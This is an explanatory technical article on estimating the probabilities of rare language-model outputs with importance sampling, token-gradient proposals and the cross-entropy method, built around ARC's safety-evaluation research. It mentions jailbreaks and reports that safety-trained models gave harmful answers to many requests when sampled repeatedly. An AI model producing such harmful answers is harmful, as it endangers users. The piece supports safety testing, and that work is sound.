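# Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo for estimating rare language-model outputs

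## What is being estimated, and why does plain sampling fail?

Rare-output estimation means estimating how often a language model will produce a specified output that is too infrequent to turn up in ordinary testing. The probability may be one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion. The same problem has long existed in finance, manufacturing and physics, and two families of methods from those fields can be applied to language models. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which the output is more common, then corrects each draw for the change. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping others while keeping the final estimate right on average.

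### Why such small probabilities matter

A deployed model handles far more queries than any developer can test. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that at this volume, a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would still occur thousands of times daily. A model can therefore give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information among billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

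If each query independently fails with probability μ, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is 1 − (1 − μ)^N. With μ = 10⁻⁶, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding no failures. But a service that handles a million queries a day has a 63% chance of at least one failure on its first day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

That calculation assumes that users send the same mix of inputs as the testers did, and they may not. Distribution shift, a change in the inputs between testing and use, can make a rare failure common even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves on a few odd prompts that together make up one in a hundred million of the test inputs. Once somebody finds one and posts it online as a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safety training), it might make up one in a thousand of the inputs users send. *Estimating the Probabilities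 of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this as the main reason for studying the problem. From an estimate based on the old mix of inputs, a developer can learn that bad inputs exist and what fraction of that mix they make up, which a run of clean tests cannot show. The estimate does not predict the failure rate under the new mix.

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. The standard remedy for bad behaviour is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that trigger the behaviour and the developer then trains the model on them. ARC took up the problem because this method fixes only failures that somebody can find. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an earlier theoretical post from ARC, argued that the worst behaviours may be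 so rare that even billions of samples contain no example, and that a developer would still need to know roughly how often they occur.

### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model still used in experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability that each token comes next.

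What happens then depends on the decoding rule. Under top-token decoding, the program always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output. Under random decoding, it draws the next token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so one prompt can lead to a different answer each time. A setting known as temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the program uses the model's probabilities as they stand, and at 0 it falls back to top-token decoding. (The search distributions in importance sampling have a temperature T of their own, which is a separate setting.)

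Under random decoding, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it (Dorman et al., 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*). This makes the probability of any one answer easy to compute, but summing the probabilities of all the answers that have some property is infeasible because there are too many of them. GPT-2 Small, for example, has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

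### The problem stated

Wu and Hilton define the task with a model M, which maps an input to an output; an input distribution, here p, which is a fully specified rule for drawing random inputs x; and a yes-or-no test C on outputs, with C = 1 when the output has the property of interest. The quantity they want is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from p.

We call this probability μ and the event C(M(x)) = 1 the target event. The value of μ depends on both the model and the input distribution, so a model's failure probability is defined only for a specified input distribution.

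The test C can be anything that a program can evaluate. In ARC's theoretical post, it is a "catastrophe detector" that checks whether an action proposed by an AI engineering assistant would cause large-scale harm. According to the post, nobody yet knows how to build a good one. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the post that accompanied Wu and Hilton's paper, gives a more modest example. It formalizes "the model writes buggy code" by passing the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and setting C = 1 if the reply ends in yes.

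Wu and Hilton use a very simple C in their experiments. The model predicts a single token by top-token decoding, and the event is that this token is a particular target token t. If M_i(x) is the logit of token i on input x, the event occurs when M_t(x) exceeds M_i(x) for every other token i. The inputs are random strings, for instance of English words, with each position drawn independently. A single token is not a worrying output, and ARC concedes in its post that a simple filter could block one. But a program can check this event exactly, and in a small model the true probability can be computed by brute force and compared with the estimates.

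### Random inputs or random answers

In ARC's setting, only the input x is random, and it determines the output. Other work fixes the prompt, samples each output token at random, and estimates the probability that the answer has property C. Yang and colleagues divide the literature by this distinction. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the distributions of inputs and outputs as separate axes of a safety evaluation.

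Angell and colleagues also showed experimentally how much a test can miss by ignoring the second axis. They gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models and had another model judge the answers. With top-token decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, at least one harmful answer appeared for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judging errors may explain some of the rise, since one answer wrongly judged harmful among the 10,000 is enough for a request to be counted.

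In both versions, the goal is to estimate the probability of a target event under a known distribution, which is p when the inputs are random and the model's own distribution over answers when the prompt is fixed. The two versions require different kinds of search, though. When the inputs are random, p is simple but the model that determines which inputs produce the event is complicated, so a method has to find unusual inputs. With a fixed prompt, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, and a method has to steer generation away from its usual outputs one token at a time.

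For this reason most methods address only one version. ARC's two importance samplers work on random inputs. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) reweights each input position separately, and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs. The activation-extrapolation methods that Wu and Hilton compared with them also work on random inputs. They fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and estimate the rare probability from its tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses ARC's setting for its newer estimator.

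Twisted sequential Monte Carlo addresses the fixed-prompt version by steering partial answers with a learned score for their chance of ending in the target event. Other methods address this version too. Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations, Yang and colleagues alter its weights, and Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and move the sampling budget between partial answers. ARC never implemented twisted sequential Monte Carlo, so its experiments cannot rank the technique. ARC wrote in its post that the technique might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but that its researchers were more interested in activation extrapolation.

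A deployed chatbot has both kinds of randomness. Its overall failure rate is the average failure probability over the prompts that users send. The failure probability for any one prompt can be far from that average. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a query can change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### The error of naive sampling

Naive sampling draws n inputs (or n answers) from the original distribution and uses the fraction that show the target event as the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals μ. The problem is that the estimate from a single repetition can be far from μ.

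Each draw counts as 1 with probability μ and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of μ(1 − μ). The mean of n independent draws has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, and dividing by μ expresses it as a fraction of the quantity being measured:

relative standard error = √((1 − μ) / (nμ)).

Dividing the error by the true probability matters because an estimate of 0 for a true probability of 10⁻⁷ is useless, even though its absolute error is only 10⁻⁷.

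When μ is tiny, 1 − μ is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(nμ), or one over the square root of the expected number of hits. A 10% error requires about 100 hits, and a 1% error requires about 10,000. Equivalently, a relative error of δ requires about 1/(μδ²) draws (Beck and Zuev, 2015, *Rare Event Simulation*).

If μ = 10⁻⁷ and n = 65,536 (2¹⁶), roughly the number of model runs Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods, the expected number of hits is about 0.007. In 99.3% of repetitions, naive sampling produces no hits, so the estimate is zero. Nearly all the others produce exactly one hit and an estimate of 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high. These errors average out, so the estimator is unbiased, but no single estimate is close to μ. Reducing the standard error to 10% of μ would take about 10⁹ draws, some 15,000 times as many.

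| True probability μ | Expected hits in 65,536 draws | Chance of at least one hit | Draws needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 48% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 6% | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 0.7% | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 0.007% | 10¹¹ |

Wu and Hilton picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and chose the budget so that naive sampling would almost never give a positive estimate. This holds for probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and below, but a token at 10⁻⁵ has nearly an even chance of appearing in the sample.

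An estimate of zero still puts an upper bound on μ. If μ were above 3/n, at least one hit would have appeared in n draws with 95% probability, so 65,536 draws without a hit make any value above about 5 × 10⁻⁵ implausible. But as Wu and Hilton note, the estimate is almost always 0 whether μ is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. For a service with a billion queries a day, 10⁻¹⁰ means a failure about every ten days, while 10⁻²⁰ means one every few hundred million years.

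More computing power helps only slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many draws. Training a model on ordinary samples to predict the event also suffers from the event's rarity. Yang and colleagues observe that such a model would see only one positive example in every 1/μ draws, or one in ten million in the case above. A better method needs a quantity that varies from draw to draw even before the event has ever occurred. In ARC's setting, an obvious candidate is the logit of the target token t, which is higher on some inputs than on others even when t never has the highest logit.

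## How does importance sampling reduce variance, and when does it mislead?

Suppose a program favours inputs with a high logit for the target token when it samples. The fraction of draws that show the target event then no longer estimates μ, so importance sampling corrects each draw with a weight. If an input is now a thousand times more likely to be drawn than before, each target event it produces counts as a thousandth of an event.

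### The identity and its condition

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, the one the program actually samples from. Let 1(x) equal 1 if x shows the target event and 0 otherwise. Then

μ = Σ p(x)·1(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·1(x),

or, written as averages,

E_p[1(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x))·1(x)].

The identity follows from multiplying and dividing by q(x), and the ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is called the importance weight. To estimate the event's probability, a program draws n inputs from q, adds up the weights of those that show the event, and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased. Naive sampling is the special case q = p, in which every weight is 1.

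Importance sampling divides by q(x), so the proposal q must give nonzero probability to every input in the event that p can produce. If q misses some of these inputs, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability under p. Angell and colleagues require q to cover everything p can produce, a stricter condition that a developer can check without knowing which inputs belong to the event.

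Computing the weight also requires a value for q(x). Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if one can compute the ratio. Someone who finds a jailbreak by trial and error has an x but no q(x), so they can't use the jailbreak to estimate a probability.

### The perfect proposal

The identity holds for good and bad proposals alike. They differ in how far a single estimate strays from μ, and one proposal brings that error to zero. It is p restricted to the event:

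q*(x) = p(x)·1(x)/μ.

Every draw from q* is a hit with weight p(x)/(p(x)/μ) = μ, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But the formula for q* contains μ, so we can't write it down without already knowing the number we want to estimate.

The formula is still useful as a target. It multiplies the probability of every event input by the same factor, 1/μ, which preserves the relative proportions of event inputs. A search that finds one event input and then produces it repeatedly has a perfect hit rate but does not preserve these proportions.

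### Scarce hits and uneven weights

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes relative variance, the estimator's variance divided by μ², as the most common measure of an importance sampler's accuracy. Relative variance splits into two parts, which correspond to the two ways of falling short of q*.

Let r be the proposal's hit rate, the probability that a draw from q shows the event. The weighted hits must average μ over all draws, so the average weight of a hit is μ/r. Individual hits vary around that average. Let χ² be the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their average weight. (This is the chi-square divergence between p and q, each restricted to the event.) The average squared contribution of a draw is then

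r·(μ/r)²·(1 + χ²) = μ²(1 + χ²)/r.

Subtracting μ² gives the variance of one draw, and dividing by μ² gives the relative variance:

(1 + χ²)/r − 1 = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

Averaging over n draws divides the variance by n. Yang and colleagues design their proposals by splitting the variance into two terms, which they call event scarcity and weight dispersion.

The event scarcity term comes from draws that miss. It is 99 at a hit rate of 1% and zero when every draw hits. The weight dispersion term comes from hits with very different weights. If a few rare hits carry most of the total weight, the estimate is too low until one of them turns up, and then it jumps. Naive sampling has no weight dispersion, so its variance comes entirely from event scarcity, a term of about 1/μ.

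A small example shows how many samples a good proposal can save. Suppose an event occurs when seven particular positions in the input each hold a particular token, and each of these tokens has probability 0.1 under p. Then μ = 0.1⁷ = 10⁻⁷. The proposal raises each of the seven probabilities to 0.8, reduces those of the other tokens at the same positions in proportion, and leaves the rest of the input distribution unchanged. Its hit rate is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Every hit has weight (0.1/0.8)⁷, about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying this by the hit rate gives 10⁻⁷, which equals μ.

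Since all hits have the same weight, χ² is zero. The relative variance per draw is 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8, compared with 10⁷ for naive sampling. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 380 draws instead of a billion.

The weights in this example are products with one factor for each position, as they generally are for text. Yang and colleagues warn that modest discrepancies at single tokens can accumulate over a long sequence into highly variable weights. This happens even at positions unrelated to the event. If a proposal disturbs 30 such positions, independently of one another and of the event, and each raises the average squared weight by 10%, together they multiply (1 + χ²) by 1.1³⁰, or about 17.

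### A second route that the proposal ignores

Now suppose the event also occurs if seven other positions each hold a particular token, again with probability 0.1 each. The two routes are equally likely and the chance of both at once is negligible, so μ is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The old proposal raises the probabilities of the first seven tokens and leaves the other seven positions unchanged. It can still produce inputs that take the second route, so the support condition holds and the estimator is still unbiased.

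With 65,536 draws, the budget in the earlier table, a run collects about 13,700 hits through the first route. In 99.3% of runs, it collects none through the second. The estimate in those runs is close to 10⁻⁷, half the true value, yet the standard error estimated from the draws is less than 1%.

The missing half comes from inputs that this proposal hardly ever draws. Inputs that take the second route usually contain few or none of the first seven tokens, because that route does not require them, and the proposal makes such inputs much rarer than they are under p. Each of the first seven positions that holds a different token multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If all seven do, the weight is about 37,000, and a single such hit among 65,536 draws would raise the estimate to 0.57.

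Squaring makes these rare weights dominate the variance. The average of w² under q equals the average of w under p, which at each of the first seven positions is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.0625. The second route therefore contributes 10⁻⁷ × 4.0625⁷, or about 1.8 × 10⁻³. Dividing by μ² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives a relative variance of about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ per draw, compared with 5 × 10⁶ for naive sampling. The proposal's variance is 9,000 times as large as naive sampling's, even though it hits the event a million times as often.

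A sample size based on variance can be larger than a decent estimate needs, because a few extreme results inflate the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, instead base the sample size on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(a‖b) is the average of log(a(x)/b(x)) when x is drawn from a, and it measures how poorly b approximates a. They prove that estimating a rare probability with small relative error takes roughly exp(KL(p restricted to the event ‖ q)) draws, provided that the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average.

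This rule gives about five draws for the first route alone and about 3 × 10¹⁰ for the second route alone, where naive sampling would need about 10⁷. So by this less strict rule too, the proposal needs thousands of times as many draws as naive sampling for the half it does not target.

Researchers in classical simulation have known about this failure for decades. A standard recipe in that field is to find the most likely way for the rare event to happen and centre the proposal on it. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases in which this recipe provably performs badly, with a variance that grows as the event gets rarer or is even infinite. In each of their examples, the event can happen in more than one way. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, note that the recipe assumes a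 single dominant way for the event to happen, that this assumption is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that the variance can exceed that of naive sampling if it is false.

Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. With a finite vocabulary and a fixed length, there are only finitely many weights, so the variance is finite as long as the support condition holds. However, the two-route example shows that finite variance does not guarantee a reliable estimate.

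Glasserman and Wang's remedy gives explicit weight to the neglected paths. In the two-route example, the program can toss a coin before each draw to decide whether to raise the probabilities of the first seven tokens or the other seven, then compute the weight from the average of the two proposals. This brings the relative variance back to about 3.8. Raising the probabilities of all fourteen tokens to 0.8 in every draw gives a relative variance of about 44,000, because each hit then includes seven positions whose probabilities were changed unnecessarily. That is still more than 100 times lower than the relative variance of naive sampling.

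Both remedies require knowing that the second route exists. An easier precaution is to mix in some of the original distribution, as Angell and colleagues do token by token. If a tenth of all draws come from p, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, the relative variance falls from 4.6 × 10¹⁰ to about 2.4 × 10⁷, roughly five times that of naive sampling. Mixing limits the variance, but the second route is still as hard to find as with naive sampling.

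### Effective sample size

In practice nobody knows the true variance, so people judge a run by the weights it produced. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which estimates how many equally weighted draws the weighted ones are worth. A hundred hits of equal weight have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them carries nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

Yang and colleagues compute the effective sample size over the hits alone and divide it by the number of hits to get a ratio between 0 and 1. As the number of draws grows, the ratio tends to 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the same divergence as in the variance split. A low ratio therefore indicates uneven weights. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the general link between effective sample size and the chi-square divergence as well known.

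A high ratio is much weaker evidence. In a typical run of the two-route example, every hit has the same weight, 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the observed ratio is exactly 1, the maximum. With unlimited draws it would be about 10⁻¹⁰. The formula uses only the weights of inputs drawn in the run, and the weights that would lower the ratio belong to inputs that were never drawn. Yang and colleagues show the same problem in a toy example where the proposal concentrates on one side of the event: most batches miss the other side and severely underestimate χ². They use effective sample size as coarse feedback during training and say it certifies nothing about unobserved routes.

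Computing the ratio over all the draws, both hits and misses, does not help either, because it then measures how far the proposal has moved from p overall. For the proposal above, the ratio's long-run value is about 1 in 18,000, or fewer than four effective draws out of 65,536. This value is the same whether the event has one route and the estimate is excellent, or it has two and the estimate is wrong by half.

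The estimated standard error has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will almost certainly have dropped below that tolerance, even if the estimate is poor. The bound in their theorem is astronomically large (about 10³⁰³ draws for a tolerance of 0.1), so they offer it as an argument of principle. In a practical example, they reweighted counts of heads from 100 fair coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and used them to estimate a quantity known to be 1. The estimated error stayed fairly small from one draw to a million, but comparison with the known answer showed that it was misleading.

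As an alternative, they propose checking the heaviest draw's share of the total weight. They expect this to work in many natural problems, but they also give a counterexample. The proposal picks one of N points uniformly, and just over half of the true distribution's probability is on one of them. Until the number of draws approaches N, a run will probably miss that point, so its weights will all be equal and its estimate will be about half the right answer. To catch such an error, a researcher needs evidence from outside the run, such as a brute-force reference value or a second proposal built in a different way.

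### Tilting towards a high score

A proposal has to come from somewhere, and the most common construction starts with a score s(x), a number that tends to be higher for inputs closer to showing the event. The logit of the target token is one such score. The exponential tilt of p by s is

q(x) = p(x)·exp(s(x)/T)/Z,

where T is the temperature and Z, the average of exp(s(x)/T) under p, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The importance weight is then Z·exp(−s(x)/T), so the higher an input scores, the less it counts. Both of ARC's importance samplers use proposals of this form, with different scores.

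Wu and Hilton justify the form by noting that it is the best possible trade between two aims. One is a high average score. The other is to stay close to p, with a penalty of T for each unit of KL(q‖p). The proof takes one line. Call the tilted distribution q_T. Writing out the definition of KL(q‖q_T) and rearranging gives, for any distribution q,

E_q[s(x)] − T·KL(q‖p) = T·log Z − T·KL(q‖q_T).

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive, since a KL divergence cannot be negative, and it is zero only when q = q_T. So the left-hand side is largest when q = q_T.

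This makes the tilt optimal for the stated trade-off between the score and KL(q‖p), but it does not necessarily give the lowest variance, because neither quantity is defined in terms of the event itself. How well the tilt works depends on T and on whether high scores coincide with the event.

A very high T leaves q almost equal to p, so hits stay rare. A very low T concentrates the draws on the inputs with the highest scores, which may be only a small part of the event. To illustrate both problems, suppose the event occurs when at least eight of ten positions hold the right token, again with probability 0.1 each, and the score is the number of right tokens. Then μ is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷.

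| Temperature T | Hit rate | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Relative variance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt (naive sampling) | 0.00004% | 2,700,000 | 0 | 2,700,000 |
| 1 | 0.024% | 4,200 | 110 | 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | almost 0 | 127,000 | 127,000 |

At T = 0.1, almost every draw is a hit, but the estimator is about 50,000 times worse than at T = 0.25. Nearly all the draws have ten correct tokens, while 98% of the event's probability belongs to inputs with exactly eight, which appear only once in about 130,000 draws. About 60% of runs with 65,536 draws contain none of these inputs, and their estimates are about a fortieth of the true value. Yang and colleagues saw the same two failures when they varied how strongly they constrained their proposal to stay close to the original model. The estimates were far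 too low when the constraint was too weak, and there were too few hits when it was too strong.

Even a well-chosen tilt leaves some error. Li and colleagues analysed the classical version, which shifts Gaussian noise towards the most likely way of causing the event, and showed that its relative error grows as the noise shrinks, in proportion to the noise strength to the power −1/4. This growth is slow compared with the fall in probability. In their two-dimensional example, cutting the noise strength a hundredfold lowered the probability from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻²⁰³, but at that rate the relative error would only roughly triple. However, the result assumes a smooth boundary around the event and a single dominant way of reaching it, neither of which is guaranteed for strings of tokens.

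No formula gives the right temperature for a language model, so Wu and Hilton tuned it by trial. They tried nine values between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one with the lowest error on 100 tokens whose probabilities lay between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, common enough to check with little computation. They tuned separately for each combination of method, model and input distribution, and the chosen values ran from 0.3 to 5. The tokens in the test were rarer. In the ten-position example, a rarer event (nine right tokens instead of eight) calls for a stronger tilt, so temperatures tuned on more common tokens may have been too high for the test. Wu and Hilton thought that tuning on more tokens, and rarer ones, would probably have improved their importance samplers moderately.

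## How is a proposal distribution built from token gradients?

The target token's logit depends on the whole input, so tilting p by this logit makes the token positions dependent on each other. A program cannot sample from the tilted distribution directly, and computing the normalizing constant Z would require summing over every possible input. If the score is instead a sum of separate scores for each position, each position can be tilted separately. The program can then draw each token independently, and normalizing each position takes only one sum over the vocabulary. ITGIS, the simpler of ARC's two importance samplers, uses a sum of this kind and gets the scores from gradients.

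### One-hot inputs and token swaps

A gradient measures how an output changes when an input changes slightly, but tokens are discrete. The input is therefore usually written as a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. Each row is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the column of the token that is present and 0 everywhere else. The model first multiplies each row by a matrix that contains a vector for every token. Multiplying by a one-hot row selects a single vector, but the multiplication is also defined for fractional entries, so the target logit M_t has a derivative with respect to every entry in the table, including those that are currently 0.

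Call the slope for token v at position i g(i, v). Replacing the present token a with v lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the linear estimate of the change in the logit is

g(i, v) − g(i, a).

The second term is the same for every candidate v, so ranking all the possible replacements at a position by slope gives the same order as ranking them by estimated change.

*HotFlip* (2017) used the same kind of estimate to find character substitutions that make text classifiers fail. Measuring the swaps exactly would take a separate forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) for each one, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, whereas the gradient takes one backward pass, a run through the network in reverse that computes all the slopes together. With 25 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, one backward pass replaces about 1.25 million forward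 passes. The estimate is less accurate than exact measurement because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and a token swap is a large one.

### From scores to a proposal

Let p_i be the input distribution at position i. Wu and Hilton define the proposal as a product q(x) = q_1(x_1)···q_k(x_k), with

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i)·exp(s_i(x_i)/T).

The score s_i(v) is the slope g(i, v) averaged over inputs drawn from q. Scaling the probabilities at each position to add up to 1 removes the constant in the slopes. A token with zero probability under p at some position keeps zero probability there, whatever its score. This matters because some of ARC's input distributions contain fixed text, such as an opening "if".

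A small example shows the whole calculation. Inputs have two positions, and the vocabulary is A, B and C. At each position, p gives A a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The target logit is the sum of one contribution from each position, listed as scores in the table below, and the highest competing logit is always 4.5. The target token therefore wins only on BC, with a logit of 5, and on CC, with 6. Each has probability 0.0001, so μ = 0.0002. Because the logit is a plain sum, the slopes equal the contributions on every input. With T = 0.5, the proposal is:

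| Position | Token | p | Score s | p·exp(s/T) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.98 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.176 |
| 1 | B | 0.01 | 2 | 0.546 | 0.098 |
| 1 | C | 0.01 | 3 | 4.034 | 0.726 |
| 2 | A | 0.98 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.193 |
| 2 | B | 0.01 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| 2 | C | 0.01 | 3 | 4.034 | 0.793 |

The program now draws BC with probability 0.098 × 0.793, or about 0.078, and gives it the weight 0.0001/0.078, or about 0.0013. It draws CC with probability 0.575 and gives it the weight 0.00017. About 65% of draws are hits, and each of the two inputs contributes 0.0001 to the estimate on average, which matches its probability under p. The relative variance per draw is about 2.6, compared with 5,000 for naive sampling. Most of the remaining variance comes from the difference between the two weights. BC and CC are equally likely under p, but the tilt makes CC the more frequent draw because its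 logit is higher, even though all logits above 4.5 count equally as hits.

### Solving a circular definition

The definition is circular because the scores are averages under q, and q depends on the scores. Averaging under p would avoid this, but it would measure each token's effect on typical inputs, where the target logit is low, and that effect can be quite different near the event.

Suppose token C at position 2 adds 2 to the logit by itself, and token B at position 1 adds 5, but only when C is present. Under p, C is present 1% of the time, so B's average slope is 0.05 and a tilt would hardly favour B. Once the proposal has raised C's probability to 40%, B's average slope is 2. B then becomes more common, which raises C's score, and at T = 0.5, B's score ends up near 5.

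ITGIS reaches such a solution by repetition. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the procedure as pseudocode:

1. Set every score to zero, which makes the first proposal equal to p.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal.
3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each input, and average the slopes over the batch.
4. Add up the weights of the inputs that show the target event, divide by the batch size, and record the result as the batch's estimate of μ.
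5. Update the scores with the new slopes, build the next proposal, and return to step 2.

After the last batch, the program returns the plain average of the recorded estimates. Wu and Hilton ran 256 batches of 256 inputs, or 65,536 inputs in total.

The update in step 5 is a weighted average of the slopes from all batches so far, with each batch weighted 0.9 times as much as the next. After the second batch, the newer slopes have 53% of the weight. Later on, the newest batch has about 10%, and much older slopes hardly count. This lets the scores follow the proposal as it moves while still averaging over a few thousand inputs. Without that averaging, chance differences in the slopes would tilt the proposal at positions that have nothing to do with the event, and a low temperature would magnify those differences.

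### What the early batches cost

Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of μ given the earlier data, even though the program used that data to choose the batch's proposal. The importance-sampling identity applies because the proposal is fixed before the batch begins and can produce everything that p can, since the exponential in the tilt is never zero. The batch's weights use the proposal that produced it, and its slopes change only the next proposal.

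Each batch influences the next, so the estimates are dependent, but Owen and Zhou (2019) show in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* that they are uncorrelated. The variance of the final average is therefore the sum of the batch variances divided by 256².

That sum includes the first batches, whose proposals are close to p. If μ = 10⁻⁷, the first batch of 256 naive draws has about a 1 in 39,000 chance of containing a hit. It almost always contributes zero, which lowers the final average by 0.4%, but a single hit would add 1/65,536 to that average, about 150 times μ. This batch alone gives the final estimate a relative standard error of 77%. The error would be 0.8% if every batch had used a proposal as good as the one in the earlier seven-token example.

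Almost no run will contain that hit, so a user normally gets a slight underestimate. The underestimate grows with the time ITGIS takes to find the event. If the first 25 batches contain no hits and the rest are accurate, the estimate is about 10% too low.

In theory, the best average weights each batch by the inverse of its variance. These variances are unknown, and Owen and Zhou advise against estimating them from the draws. A batch without hits has an estimate of zero and an estimated variance of zero, so it would get infinite weight. Among batches with hits, those with high estimates tend to have high estimated variances too, and giving them less weight biases the estimated probability of a harmful event downwards.

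Owen and Zhou's rule fixes the weights in advance, in proportion to the square root of the batch number. They prove that the resulting variance is at most 12.5% higher than with the best weights when the variance of the k-th batch falls as k to some power between 0 and −1. A successful run of ITGIS can improve far faster than that, so this bound isn't guaranteed for ITGIS. Still, in the example above the rule would reduce the first batch's contribution to the standard error from 77% to about 7%. Discarding a preset number of early batches would remove that contribution, also without introducing bias.

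### Choosing the temperature

Wu and Hilton used a search to choose temperatures for ITGIS, which ranged from 0.30 to 5.00. If one token's score is one logit higher than another's, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other in the proposal by 28 at T = 0.30, but by only 1.2 at T = 5.

In one setting, the chosen T was the highest one tried, so an even higher T, which gives a weaker tilt, might have done better there. A weak tilt makes sense where gradients poorly predict the effects of actual token swaps, because it keeps the importance weights fairly even. Within each setting, every target token got the same T, whether its probability was 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵.

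### Fitting to hits instead of gradients

The cross-entropy method, an older technique from operations research, can also build a proposal with independent positions, but it fits the proposal to hits. It searches a chosen family of proposals for the one that minimises KL(q*‖q), where q* is the perfect proposal (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005, *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*). The same divergence determines the required number of draws in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. For independent positions, the minimising q_i(v) is the weighted share of hits that have token v at position i.

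With enough hits, the cross-entropy fit can beat a gradient tilt. In the three-token example, half of the weighted hits are BC and half are CC. The fit would give B and C a probability of 0.5 each at position 1 and C a probability of 1 at position 2, which is q*. ITGIS puts too much probability on CC because it favours inputs with a high logit, while the cross-entropy fit depends only on which inputs belong to the event.

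Fitting a proposal to hits requires having some hits first, and De Boer and colleagues say that fitting directly to draws from p is useful only when the probability is about 10⁻⁵ or more. For rarer events, they start with a lower threshold. The program fits a proposal to the highest-scoring 1% to 10% of its draws, draws again from that proposal, and raises the threshold, repeating these steps until it reaches the real event. It then discards everything except the final proposal and estimates μ from a fresh sample, so the average doesn't include draws from the poor early rounds.

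One demonstration of the cross-entropy method estimates the probability that the shortest route through a network of five links with random lengths exceeds a given length. Naive sampling with 10⁸ draws gave an estimate of 1.30 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of 3%, in about 6,350 seconds. The cross-entropy method used five rounds of 1,000 draws and a final sample of 100,000. It gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with the same relative error in about three seconds.

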